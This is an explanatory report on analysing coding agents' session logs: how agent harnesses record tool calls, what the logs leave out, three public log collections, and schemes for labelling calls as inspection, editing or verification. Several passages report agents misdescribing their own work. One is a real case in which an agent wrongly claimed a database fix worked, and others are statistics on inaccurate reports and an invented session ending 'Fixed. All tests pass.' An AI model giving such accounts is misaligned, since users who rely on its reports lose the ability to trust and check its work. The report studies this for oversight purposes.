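# Tool-call trace analysis of autonomous coding agents

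## Coding agents, tool calls and session logs

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The user describes the task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test or adding a command-line option, and the agent then searches the project, opens and changes files, and runs commands. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are two widely used coding agents. Both log each session, including the agent's tool calls, their inputs and their results. Tool-call trace analysis uses these logs to establish what an agent did, in what order, and whether its own description of the work is accurate.

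### The agent loop

The model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), gives it tools, runs the calls it requests and writes the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call by naming a tool and supplying the input. If the model requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a further call, which returns control to the user.

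In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests the tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the output as a separate item with the same identifier as the request, so anyone who reads the log later can match the output to its command. The separate items also distinguish the command, which the model wrote, from the output, which the computer produced. This makes a tool result stronger evidence than the model's own sentences. It is not a perfect guarantee, since the model chooses the command, and a command such as `echo` prints whatever text the model put into it.

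The number of tool calls per task varies widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. It divides each session into requests, one for each task the user sets, and each request into steps, each consisting of one model query and any resulting tool calls. Requests averaged 8.8 queries and 10.8 tool calls, but the median request had only 2 tool calls, and the top 1% had 113 or more. Sessions had a median of 25 tool calls and a mean of about 101, reflecting a long tail of very large sessions. The developers came from the research group's own circle and were building and evaluating systems, so the figures may not hold for other users.

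The harness also affects how an agent works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, meaning the conversation, file contents and command outputs available to the model at a given moment. Tools differ between harnesses. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for reading files, whereas the agent in Bolin's example reads a file through the general shell tool. When the context grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction, and detailed instructions from early in the session can get lost. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of their sessions. In such a session, the agent may describe its early work from a summary. For these reasons, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and harness together.

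### What a session leaves behind

The session log is a file that stores one session's messages, tool calls, results and, usually, timestamps. Zhu and colleagues note that Claude Code and Codex both save one by default, in different formats. An analyst can extract the trace from the log. The trace is the ordered sequence of calls and results, which other writers call a trajectory or a transcript.

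Artifacts are the files, commits, pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting them) and deployed builds that remain after a session ends. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, rather than what it writes in the conversation. A person can inspect the artifacts without opening the log, but will see only an end state. If the agent made a change and reversed it ten minutes later, the finished file may contain no sign of either action.

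The final report is the message in which the agent tells its user what it did and what state the work is in. Bolin gives a one-line example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". In the loop he describes, this message also ends the turn, because the harness stops when the model stops requesting tools. The loop does not compare the message with the files, so the work counts as complete on the agent's side whether or not the code is correct.

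The session log, the changed files and the agent's final report can disagree because they are produced in different ways. The harness writes the log while the calls run, the tools change the files, and the model writes the report at the end from whatever is then in its context. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a coding agent may say that a bug is fixed, but whether it is fixed depends on the code.

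### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Researchers mostly score coding agents on the artifact alone. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request with the change that the project's developers eventually accepted. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change. It does not receive the tests that came with the developers' solution, which is why people call them hidden tests. Afterwards the grader applies the model's patch and runs them. At least one test per task fails before the developers' solution and passes after it; a median of 51 others check that existing behaviour still works. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes, and the benchmark's score is the resolve rate:

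resolve rate = tasks resolved / tasks in the benchmark

The best model of 2023 reached 1.96%. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a later set of 500 hand-checked tasks, rose from 40% to over 80% within a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that set as increasingly contaminated, meaning that some of its material has appeared in models' training data, and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

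Pass/fail labels can be wrong even about the code itself. Developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* observes that such tests can reject other valid solutions. Tests can also pass patches that maintainers would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. They rejected some for poor style and others because they broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. To account for inconsistent reviewing, METR scaled its results to the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human patches that the projects had already merged. After the adjustment, roughly half of the test-passing patches would still not have been merged. The agents date from mid-2024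 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to review, so the figure is weak evidence of what a newer agent could do with feedback.

A larger omission is that the label "resolved" doesn't show how the agent did the work. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that resolve the same task from the pytest project. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, takes 10 steps with no failed action. OpenCode, an open-source harness running the model GLM-5, takes 49, with repeated failures and recoveries. Both runs receive the same label. Someone choosing between the two systems would want to know about the extra 39 steps, as would anyone trying to find out why an agent is slow or expensive.

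The grader runs the hidden tests after the session, so an agent can pass whether it tested its work thoroughly or ran no tests and happened to be right. The pass or fail label also doesn't show whether the agent's report is accurate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent can leave a task unfinished and describe it accurately, and an agent can also do a task well and misdescribe what it did.

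### The user who did not watch

In everyday use there are normally no hidden tests. The user has the changed code, a log that may run to hundreds of calls, and the agent's report, which takes a few seconds to read. Yang and colleagues argue that the report becomes the primary account of the work, because developers rarely follow each action and often hand over a task so they can do something else. An agent that resumes the work in a new session may also rely on the report.

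Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve each action. In the current version, according to Anthropic's guide, an interactive session in the terminal or VS Code starts in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Many users had stopped approving each step before this change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they were still paying attention. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Users depend most on the agent's report in long runs, and the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in the three months to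 January 2026.

A real session reported by Yang and colleagues illustrates the risk. A user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and said they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked again and found that its setup routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The edit was real and visible in the changed files, but the agent's claim about its effect was false, and this was discovered only because the user tested the program.

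In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 22.58% involved inaccurate statements by the agent about its own work. That share grew over time, even as the overall rate of such episodes fell. Because it is a share of objections, it does not show how often agents' reports are wrong. It leaves out false statements that nobody noticed, and users who rely on the reports are the least likely to notice them.

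### A constructed session

In the following invented session, a user asks a coding agent to fix the function `parse_date`, which fails on dates written like "7 Oct 2026". The harness provides four tools, for searching, reading files, editing files and running shell commands, and logs ten calls.

| Call | Time | Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:03 | search | `parse_date` | matches in `src/dates.py` and `tests/test_dates.py` |
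| 2 | 10:14:07 | read | `src/dates.py` | contents of the file |
| 3 | 10:14:12 | read | `tests/test_dates.py` | contents of the file |
| 4 | 10:14:31 | shell | one-line Python script that calls `parse_date` on "7 Oct 2026" | `ValueError`, the error the user described |
| 5 | 10:15:20 | edit | `src/dates.py`: add a format for dates with a month name | edit applied |
| 6 | 10:15:29 | shell | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 1 failed, 11 passed |
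| 7 | 10:16:11 | edit | `src/dates.py`: change the order in which the function tries its formats | edit applied |
| 8 | 10:16:19 | shell | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 12 passed |
| 9 | 10:16:48 | shell | `sed -i 's/fmt/date_format/g' src/dates.py` | no output, exit code 0 |
| 10 | 10:16:55 | shell | `git diff` | the changes to `src/dates.py` since the last commit |

The `sed` command in call 9 replaces one piece of text with another throughout a file, apparently to give a variable a clearer name. An exit code of 0 means the command ended without reporting an error. The agent makes no commit, so the only artifact is the changed `src/dates.py`. At 10:17:10 the agent sends its final report, which reads in full: "Fixed. All tests pass."

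A benchmark would run its hidden tests on that file and record the session as a pass or a fail. That result would leave out most of what a careful reader wants to know, including the order in which the agent inspected the code, edited it and verified the result. Call 9 may belong with the edits in calls 5 and 7, although it went through the shell. Calls 4, 6, 8 and 10 all returned some information about the code, but the result wouldn't show which of them were checks, or which version of the file they checked. "All tests" could mean the twelve tests in one file or every test the project has. The result also wouldn't show whether the whole log and the finished file support the agent's four-word message to the user.

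## What a session log records and what it leaves out

Real logs are messier than the ten-row table above. Claude Code and Codex write JSONL files, in which each line is a record with named fields. A single tool call takes at least two records, one for the request and one for the result. Other records hold messages, token counts, session titles and settings. Claude Code keeps its files on the user's machine, in a folder named after the directory where the user started it. *Codex CLI Session Analytics* (2026) reports that Codex has written comparable files to `~/.codex/sessions/` since September 2025. The Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers, and GitHub displays its logs on the repository's Agents tab.

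Anthropic publishes no description of Claude Code's record format, and the format has changed while outsiders were studying it, as Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary* notes. The fullest account is the *Claude Code Adapter* from SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project. It reports what the project's developers found in the history of one development machine, about 2,970 files and 365,825 records at the main count. Its percentages describe only that machine and a few months of software versions, but the pitfalls it documents can affect anyone who reads these files.

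### One call, field by field

Call 6 of the constructed session ran `pytest tests/test_dates.py`. In a Claude Code log, the request would be a `tool_use` block with an identifier, the tool's name (`Bash`) and the raw input, which for this tool is the whole command. A later record would hold the output in a `tool_result` block with the same identifier. Matching the two by identifier is safer than matching them by position, because a model can request several tools in one response and their results can be logged between parts of that response. Apache SkyWalking checked 103,503 identifiers and found exactly one result for each after removing duplicate records. In a later count, seven calls had no result, and each was on the last line of its file.

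*claude session file schema*, a description by an outside developer, lists the fields that surround these blocks: a session identifier (`sessionId`), a record identifier (`uuid`), a pointer to the previous record (`parentUuid`), the time, and often the working directory, program version and git branch. The spelling of a field name usually indicates its origin. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* explains that names with underscores, like `tool_use_id`, belong to content that the model's API defines, while camel-case names, like `parentUuid`, belong to the harness's bookkeeping.

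Several of these fields are not fully reliable. Record identifiers should be unique, but Claude Code sometimes writes a block of old records a second time just before compaction, and 1,533 identifiers in Apache SkyWalking's count appeared twice. In 314 cases, the second copy had lost the command's printed output. An analyst who keeps both copies therefore counts some calls twice, while keeping only the second copy loses some of that output. The order of lines in the file is a better guide to sequence than the timestamps, because 2.76% of timestamped records were out of order even without the duplicates.

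The error flag, `is_error`, was present on only 85.5% of results, and a missing flag doesn't mean the call succeeded. SyFI TraceLab, the project page for the data of Zhu and colleagues, counts only calls where the flag is true as errors, so its error rates are best read as minimums. The flag also shows whether a call returned an error, not whether the agent made progress. Call 4 of the constructed session ended in a `ValueError`, which the agent needed to see to reproduce the bug.

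Token counts need the most care. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. Claude Code splits each model response across about two records on average, and in the main log it repeats the response's final token count in each record. Adding up the counts from every record overstated the total by a factor of 2.18 across the machine's history and by a factor of 9 in the worst case. Apache SkyWalking uses the count from the last record of each response, in line order, and discards it if the log gives no stop reason for that response, because the count is then usually a placeholder from the start of the stream.

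Codex and the Copilot cloud agent record most of the same events in other formats. Each Codex line has a timestamp, a type and a payload, according to the schema on docs.rs. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes Copilot entries that each hold a piece of model output, a user message or a tool result.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool request | `tool_use` block: identifier, name, input | `function_call` record: identifier, name, arguments | tool call within an entry of model output |
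| Result | `tool_result` block, often with a fuller `toolUseResult` copy | `function_call_output` record | separate tool-result entry |
| Token counts | on each record of a response | in separate `token_count` events | for each step |
| Reasoning | usually an empty block | encrypted, with a token count | text |
| Link to the code | git branch, on individual records | commit and branch at the start of the session | pull request and branch of the task |

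The word "session" means different things in different products. In Claude Code, a session can contain many user requests, and resuming it weeks later adds to the same file. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* calls the whole conversation a thread and a single request, with the work that follows it, a turn. On GitHub, a task is what a developer assigns to the agent, and a session is one run of the agent on that task in a fresh environment. A GitHub session therefore corresponds to one turn in Codex.

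### One row per model call

To compare Claude Code with Codex, Zhu and colleagues converted both log formats into one table. Each row is one step (a model call with its tool calls). It contains the token counts and an ordered list of events with their times (user messages, reasoning, output, tool calls, results). If the model requested one tool at a time, the constructed session would fill eleven rows, ten with a tool call and a last one with the model's message "Fixed. All tests pass."

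The conversion matters most for tokens, because the two providers use similar names for different quantities. At each step the model rereads the conversation so far, most of which the provider has already processed and stored in a cache. Zhu and colleagues split the input into tokens read from this cache and tokens that the provider had to process afresh:

- Claude Code: cached = `cache_read_input_tokens`; fresh = `input_tokens` + `cache_creation_input_tokens`
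- Codex: cached = `cached_input_tokens`; fresh = total input tokens − `cached_input_tokens`

If a step rereads 120,000 cached tokens and adds 900, Codex reports a total input of 120,900. Claude Code's `input_tokens` field holds at most 900, because it excludes tokens read from the cache. Comparing the two fields directly would make it seem that Codex had read over a hundred times as much.

The table also simplifies what triggered each row. If a user types a message while the agent is working, the harness delivers it with the next tool result, and the table counts the row as tool-triggered. Counts of tool-triggered rows therefore slightly overstate how long an agent worked without human input.

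### How long a tool ran

Codex reports the execution time of most tool calls. Claude Code does so for only three tools (two for the web and one that starts subagents), so Zhu and colleagues derive the figure from timestamps:

duration = time of the result − time of the call

If the log shows the request for call 6 at 10:15:29 and its result at 10:15:41, the derived duration is 12 seconds, but the harness may have spent nine of those seconds waiting for the user to approve the command. Because this interval also includes queueing and model delay, Apache SkyWalking does not call it execution time. Claude Code can export tool durations through a separate telemetry channel, but only if someone enabled it beforehand.

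Codex logs contain both measures, which allows a test of the timestamp method. For 253,391 Codex calls, Zhu and colleagues computed the time around each call that the reported execution time did not explain:

unexplained time = max(0, time between timestamps − reported execution time)

The median gap between a call's duration by timestamps and by the harness's own measure was 0.13 seconds, and the 90th percentile was 0.24, so the timestamps are good enough for a typical call. At the 99th percentile the gap reached 10 seconds. Totals are much less reliable. Calls to `exec_command`, the tool that runs shell commands, took 97.8 hours by timestamps, nearly three times the 33.8 hours measured by the harness. Permission requests are the suspected cause, but this is unconfirmed, and there were no comparable data for Claude Code.

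The execution time logged for a tool call can be correct and still understate how long the command ran. Codex moves long commands into the background and then waits for them with a second tool, `write_stdin`. The log may therefore record most of a slow test run's duration under the later `write_stdin` calls, not the call that started the test.

Adding up the durations of parallel calls overstates how long the user waited. Three file reads that start together and take ten seconds each add up to thirty seconds of tool time, although only ten have passed. To find the user's waiting time, an analyst has to merge the overlapping intervals before adding them. Apache SkyWalking saw up to 16 tool calls in one model response. Most responses contain only one, so the effect on an average is small, but it can be large in sessions where an agent reads many files at once.

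Time spent waiting for the user distorts session length more than anything else. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, it made up 92.3% of all session time, and the mean session lasted 8.2 hours while the median lasted 5.1 minutes. Capping each pause at one hour reduced the mean to 1.8 hours. One transcript on the SkyWalking machine contained a 659-hour gap before the user resumed in the same file. Saying that an agent "worked for eight hours" therefore means little without explaining how pauses were counted.

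### What is missing, and the errors that follow

In the Claude Code and Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the model's reasoning is encrypted. On the SkyWalking machine, the reasoning blocks had no text in 2,603 of the 2,604 files that contained them, because Claude Code asks the provider to leave it out. The exception was a subagent running the small model Haiku 4.5. Eleven subagents of the same type in the same session ran Opus 5 and left no reasoning text. An analyst could mistake missing text for a lack of reasoning, but is more often tempted to guess at the agent's motives. The constructed log shows that the agent reordered the date formats after a failed test, but not why it chose that fix over another.

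**File changes in shell commands.** When Claude Code's main agent uses the edit or write tool, the log includes a patch with the exact lines that changed. For a shell command, the log includes only the command and its output. Call 9 of the constructed session changed `src/dates.py` with `sed` and printed nothing. Counting edit-tool calls would give two changes to the file instead of three. Subagents' logs include the input to the edit tool, but they had no patch in any of the 453 results that Apache SkyWalking examined.

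Claude Code may keep two versions of a long tool result. The `tool_result` block is part of the conversation with the model, and the `toolUseResult` field is the harness's own copy. In 516 cases where the output was too long and spilled into a separate file, Claude Code had cut the block to about 28 kilobytes less than the harness's copy. A search of the shorter version can miss a failing test. The longer version may contain an error message that the model never received, so an analyst could wrongly accuse the agent of ignoring it.

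**Subagents.** A coding agent can hand part of a task to another agent, which has its own context and, in Claude Code, its own log file. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code did this at least once in 48% of its sessions. The main log shows the assignment and a reply, which for background work only confirms that the subagent has started. The subagent's searching, reading and testing are logged separately, so someone who reads only the main file may think that the agent edited code it had never looked at. Finding all the subagent files takes some effort because Claude Code stores them at two levels of folders. On the SkyWalking machine, a search of the upper level found 107 of 2,910.

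**Compaction.** After compaction, the old records remain in the log, but the model works from a summary. The log may therefore show a test failure from two hours earlier that was in the model's context when it wrote its report only if the summary mentioned it. Claude Code marks compaction with a special record that has no ordinary pointer to the record before it, so software that follows those pointers backwards stops there and misses the earlier part of the session. Zhu and colleagues instead inferred compaction from token counts, looking for a drop of at least 64,000 input tokens from near the session's peak without a quick recovery. They found at least one such drop in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions.

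According to *claude code session continuation* (2026), Claude Code sometimes continues a conversation in a new session file, and anyone who reads the files separately misses the connection. The first file then looks like a session that broke off without a report, and the second like one that began in the middle of a task. Apache SkyWalking, however, found nothing on disk that reliably linked two sessions, possibly because it studied later versions of Claude Code.

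Claude Code records tool results and some of its own notices under the type `user`. When a person types a message while the agent is busy, Claude Code queues it and stores it in a different kind of record. On the SkyWalking machine, these queued messages made up a third of everything people had typed. Counting every `user` record therefore gives far too many human messages, but filtering out the automatic ones gives too few unless the queued messages are added.

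In a February 2026 note, METR asked whether transcripts could replace expensive experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers. It analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. To measure the time people spent with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows that contained at least one human-typed message, counting each window once even if the person was active in several sessions. It then divided the estimated time without AI by the time spent with AI. The resulting time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 for different people, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

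The second number depends on knowing which messages a person typed. Some users have Claude Code start further sessions, and the instructions it writes for those sessions can look the same in the log as a human's. Each instruction mistaken for human typing could add a window of supposed human work and make the savings look smaller than they were. METR checked 100 random messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. With zero errors in 100, the true rate could still be around 3%, and the check could only catch messages that looked wrong to a reader. That is probably harmless for METR's rough estimate, but it would matter more in a study of how often people supervise their agents.

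Logs can also disappear. Claude Code deletes old transcripts, and on the SkyWalking machine, 330 of the 345 sessions in the prompt history no longer had one. In a dozen cases the main log was gone but the subagents' logs survived. Someone studying last year's work from local files may find only the recent part of it.

### Three collections of logs

Researchers have released three large collections of logs from real use. The largest is more than sixty times the size of the smallest, and they differ widely in what a reader can do with them.

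| | TraceLab | SWE-chat | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 432,510 | 1,996,558 | 28,487,431 |
| Sessions, as each defines them | 4,265 | almost 18,000 | 635,886 |
| Source | 43 developers | 707 public repositories | 40,565 public repositories |
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex | eight main agents, about 69% Claude Code | almost entirely the Copilot cloud agent |
| Text of prompts, commands and results | removed | included | included |
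| Link to the finished work | none | commits, with the author of each line | pull requests, but no commits |
| How a session gets in | the research group's own use | the developer installs a logging tool and publishes its records | GitHub displays it publicly |

Zhu and colleagues built TraceLab to study the load that agents place on the servers that run the models. To protect privacy, they replaced messages, tool inputs and tool outputs with character counts. A row shows that an agent ran a shell command, when it ran and how long it was in characters, but not whether it ran the tests or deleted a folder. TraceLab is therefore good evidence on timing but very weak evidence on what the agents were doing. SWE-chat and AgentLogs keep the commands.

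Tool-call averages from AgentLogs, TraceLab and SWE-chat should be compared per request, because a session in AgentLogs is one execution in response to one request. AgentLogs averages 45.6 calls per session. TraceLab averages 101.4 calls per session but 10.8 per request, and SWE-chat's totals work out at about 9 per user prompt. The Copilot agent in AgentLogs therefore makes four or five times as many calls per request as the agents in the other two. A plausible reason is that developers give a cloud agent a complete assignment and come back later, while those at a terminal often ask small questions. About 14% of the Copilot agent's calls also deal with setup and progress updates.

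All three collections are growing or due for new releases, so a figure should be cited with its release. SyFI TraceLab now contains 665,453 steps, up from 357,161 in the paper. The share of agent-written code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in SWE-chat's April 2026 release to 59.4% in its September 2026 release. Agents may have improved in that time, but the rise may also partly reflect a different group of users, since the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

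### Why opt-in logs favour success

SWE-chat depends on a tool called Entire, which records agent sessions for developers who install it. Entire saves each record as a checkpoint attached to a commit and puts it on a separate branch of the repository, where the researchers can find it if the repository is public. Because developers choose whether to install Entire, the collection is skewed toward early adopters who don't mind publishing their conversations, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection also omits sessions that don't lead to a commit, such as those in which the developer discards all of the agent's changes.

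The second filter removes the worst failures. It does not remove every session in which the agent's code was unwanted, because a commit can consist of the developer's own lines, as it does in a quarter of SWE-chat's sessions. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much the missing sessions could matter. A language model had scored the success of each captured session from 0 to 100, with an average of 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be:

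true average = (1 − *a*) × 73.2

Counting the missing sessions as zero gives 65.9 if one session in ten is missing, and 51.2 if three in ten are. Nobody knows the real share. Zero may be too low, since a developer can learn something from a failed attempt. But any comparison of successful and failed sessions in this data leaves out an unknown number of the clearest failures.

Richards and colleagues avoided both filters by collecting whatever GitHub displays for public repositories with at least ten stars, including sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose pull request nobody merged. This makes AgentLogs the best of the three for studying failure, but the model is unknown for 25.3% of sessions, the instructions in a repository's configuration file are often missing from the session record, and only 2.18% of the repositories examined had used the platform at all. AgentLogs also cannot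 correct for how people choose which tasks to give agents. As METR points out, people mostly give agents the tasks they expect them to manage, so a high success rate in any of these collections is weak evidence of how agents would perform on the tasks that developers kept for themselves.

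## Sorting tool calls into inspection, editing and verification

A session log gives the name and input of each tool call, but not its purpose. To find out whether an agent read the code before changing it, or tested the result, an analyst has to label each call as inspection, editing or verification. For shell calls, this is only possible if the log still contains the commands, as the logs in SWE-chat and AgentLogs do.

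### From a logged call to a phase

The analyst first parses each shell call, because one call can contain several commands. For example, `cd /home/ana/dates && pytest tests/test_dates.py` changes directory and then runs tests. A program that looked only at the first word would miss the test run. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits composite calls into their parts before labelling them.

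Next, the analyst normalises the target, which is the file, folder or search term that the call acts on. Agents working on separate copies of a project use different paths for the same file. Shu and colleagues' TraceProbe framework makes file paths relative to the top of the repository, so `/home/ana/dates/src/dates.py` and `/tmp/run7/src/dates.py` become `src/dates.py`.

The tool and its input then determine the action type, such as reading a file, searching, writing a file or running a command. The phase comes last because it also depends on what happened earlier in the session. For example, running `pytest` before any edit counts as inspection because it shows how the original code behaves, while running it after an edit counts as verification because it tests the change.

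Harnesses name their tools differently, so a study covering many of them needs a lot of preparation. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses 45 parsers to handle 15 families of log formats. The parsers recognise 97 tool-call patterns and 87 shell-command patterns. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) mapped the tools they knew automatically and sorted the remaining actions by hand, but 8.3% of the actions fitted none of their categories.

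### Why the tool name is not enough

An agent can use the same file-creation tool to write a script that reproduces a bug, to fix the application or to add a test for a finished fix. It may read a test file to learn what the code should do or, after an edit, to choose which tests to run. Liu and colleagues point out that even `cat`, which normally prints a file, overwrites one when the agent redirects its output, as in `cat > src/dates.py`.

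The same tool, such as `edit`, can serve different phases, so an early approach was to classify several calls together. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the harness of that name, assigns phases to common sequences of three actions. When a run opens with "create, edit, python", the agent is writing and running a script to trigger the bug, so the sequence counts as reproduction. Three edits in a row at turns 9 to 11 count as editing.

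Shell calls are the most ambiguous. Fan, Zhang and colleagues ran models with predefined tools and then with little more than Bash, a shell (*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, 2026). Sorting calls in the Bash runs by tool name would put searches, edits and tests into one category. Models that were good at Bash also combined several operations in one call, so giving each call a single label would lose more information about them than about weaker models.

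*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Code, which has dedicated editing tools, and Mini-SWE-Agent, which works through shell commands. Mini-SWE-Agent edits with commands such as `sed -i` or with scripts it writes for the purpose, so an analyst who counted only calls to editing tools would miss almost all of its edits.

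A Python command can be hard to classify even when the analyst knows that an edit came before it. Hu and colleagues classified scripts by their code. They called a script a patch if it modified source files, a test if it contained an explicit pass/fail check, and a probe if it only displayed information, such as the value of a variable. Of the short inline scripts that agents kept regenerating in nearly the same form, 81% to 93% were probes. The percentages cover only these repeated scripts, and a probe can still help an agent judge its fix. But counting every Python run after an edit as a test would probably overstate the amount of testing.

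### Thirteen symbols from fixed text rules

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) used 13 symbols to encode 9,374 runs by 19 agents. They assigned the symbols using regular expressions, which search for fixed patterns in the text of the call and its result.

| Group | What the rules distinguish |
|---|---|
| Locating code | viewing a whole file (Lb), viewing a range of lines (Lt), searching |
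| Patching | edit with no error (P), edit followed by a syntax error (Ps) or an import error (Pi), another edit to the same file (Pr) |
| Validation | test run with no error (Vp), with a test failure (Vf) or with a runtime error (Ve), reproduction script (Vr) |
| Other | installing or building software (E), everything else, such as `cd` or submitting the patch (G) |

Many earlier schemes used only the agent's action. Adding the result lets an analyst tell an edit that worked from one that broke the file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs of the SWE-agent harness on the same Django task, one with Claude 4 Sonnet and one with GPT-4. The runs are almost the same length, at 37 and 36 actions, but Claude edited the source once, without a syntax error, while GPT-4 edited it many times and produced 28 syntax errors. In the constructed session about `parse_date`, the same rules would separate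 the failed test run in call 6 (Vf) from the successful one in call 8 (Vp).

The scheme counts a reproduction script as validation even if the agent runs it before changing anything. Such a run is inspection in the sense used here, because there is no change to test yet. Adding up all four validation symbols can therefore make an agent that reproduces bugs carefully appear to test its fixes more than it does.

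Mehtiyev and Assunção cite 18 failures among the 9,374 runs as a sign that classification errors are minor. This is weak evidence, because a rule can process a whole run without failing and still give some calls the wrong symbol.

### TraceProbe's action types and effects

Shu and colleagues label each of the agent's steps by action and, separately, by effect. They first assign the step one of nine action types: file read, file write, search, command, plan, navigate, fetch, subagent start or reasoning. They then use fixed rules to add the effect label.

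| Effect label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Survived | a write is still there at the end of the run |
| Reverted | a later write to the same file overwrites it |
| Failed | the action did not succeed |
| Justified | the agent read or searched a task-relevant file, or ran a validation command |
| Off-anchor | a read or search succeeded, but outside the task-relevant files |
| Recorded | a plan update, navigation step, web fetch or subagent start succeeded |
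| Reasoning | the step contains only reasoning (left out of the percentages) |

On a benchmark, the task-relevant files are those that the developers' own patch changed, so "off-anchor" is a judgement in hindsight. An agent may need to read a neighbouring file to understand the one it will edit, but that read would still count as off-anchor. Outside a benchmark, TraceProbe can infer relevance from the writes that survived and from test and import references. Relevance then depends partly on the agent's own choices, so if the agent edited the wrong file, reading that file could count as justified.

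As Shu and colleagues acknowledge, a "survived" label doesn't mean that an edit is correct either. A wrong edit survives if nobody undoes it, and when an agent replaces a poor first attempt with a good one, the first attempt is labeled "reverted".

The labels show differences between harnesses. With GPT-5.4, the median share of actions that survived was 36.2% in Codex and 16.7% in OpenCode, and the median share that failed was 8.0% in Codex and 17.6% in OpenCode. TraceProbe's separate measure of tool success had a median of 100% for OpenCode with the same model, so the two measures must count different things as failure.

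TraceProbe also uses the main event in each step to assign it one of six workflow phases: understand, plan, implement, debug, validate or report. "Understand", "implement" and "validate" correspond roughly to inspection, editing and verification. "Debug" has no single equivalent, since debugging can involve reproducing an error, looking for its cause and choosing a fix.

### Phases and graphs in Graphectory

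Liu and colleagues use three phases (localisation, patching and validation) plus a "general" label for actions such as submitting the patch. Their localisation phase is close to what this report calls inspection, but it also includes writing a script to reproduce the bug.

To build the rules, two of the researchers and the model GPT-5 independently listed the phases that each tool or command could serve. The two researchers resolved disagreements through discussion, taking GPT-5's reasoning into account. Some tools had only one possible phase. For the others, the rules assign a phase based on whether the call acts on a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything.

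| Call | Acts on | Before the first patch | After the first patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a file, including `sed` and redirection | application file | patching | patching |
| | test file | localisation | validation |
| Read, search or list files | application file | localisation | localisation |
| | test file | localisation | validation |
| Run `python` or `pytest` | any | localisation | validation |

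These rules resolve most of the ambiguities above, but a single mistake can affect many later labels. The command `sed -n '10,20p' src/dates.py` only prints lines 10 to 20, but the published rule, taken literally, treats every `sed` command on an application file as a patch. All later runs of `python` would then count as validation, although the agent had changed nothing.

Liu and colleagues build a graph, called Graphectory, from the labelled actions. Each distinct action, defined by its type and arguments, is a node, and repeating an action adds another edge to its existing node. Temporal edges show the order of actions. Structural edges connect folders to their files and files to their blocks of code, so the graph shows when an agent entered the wrong folder and had to go back. Because repeats share a node, one node can belong to two phases. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand,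 2026) shows a run in which the agent used the same command before and after its patch, and that command's node has the colours of both localisation and validation.

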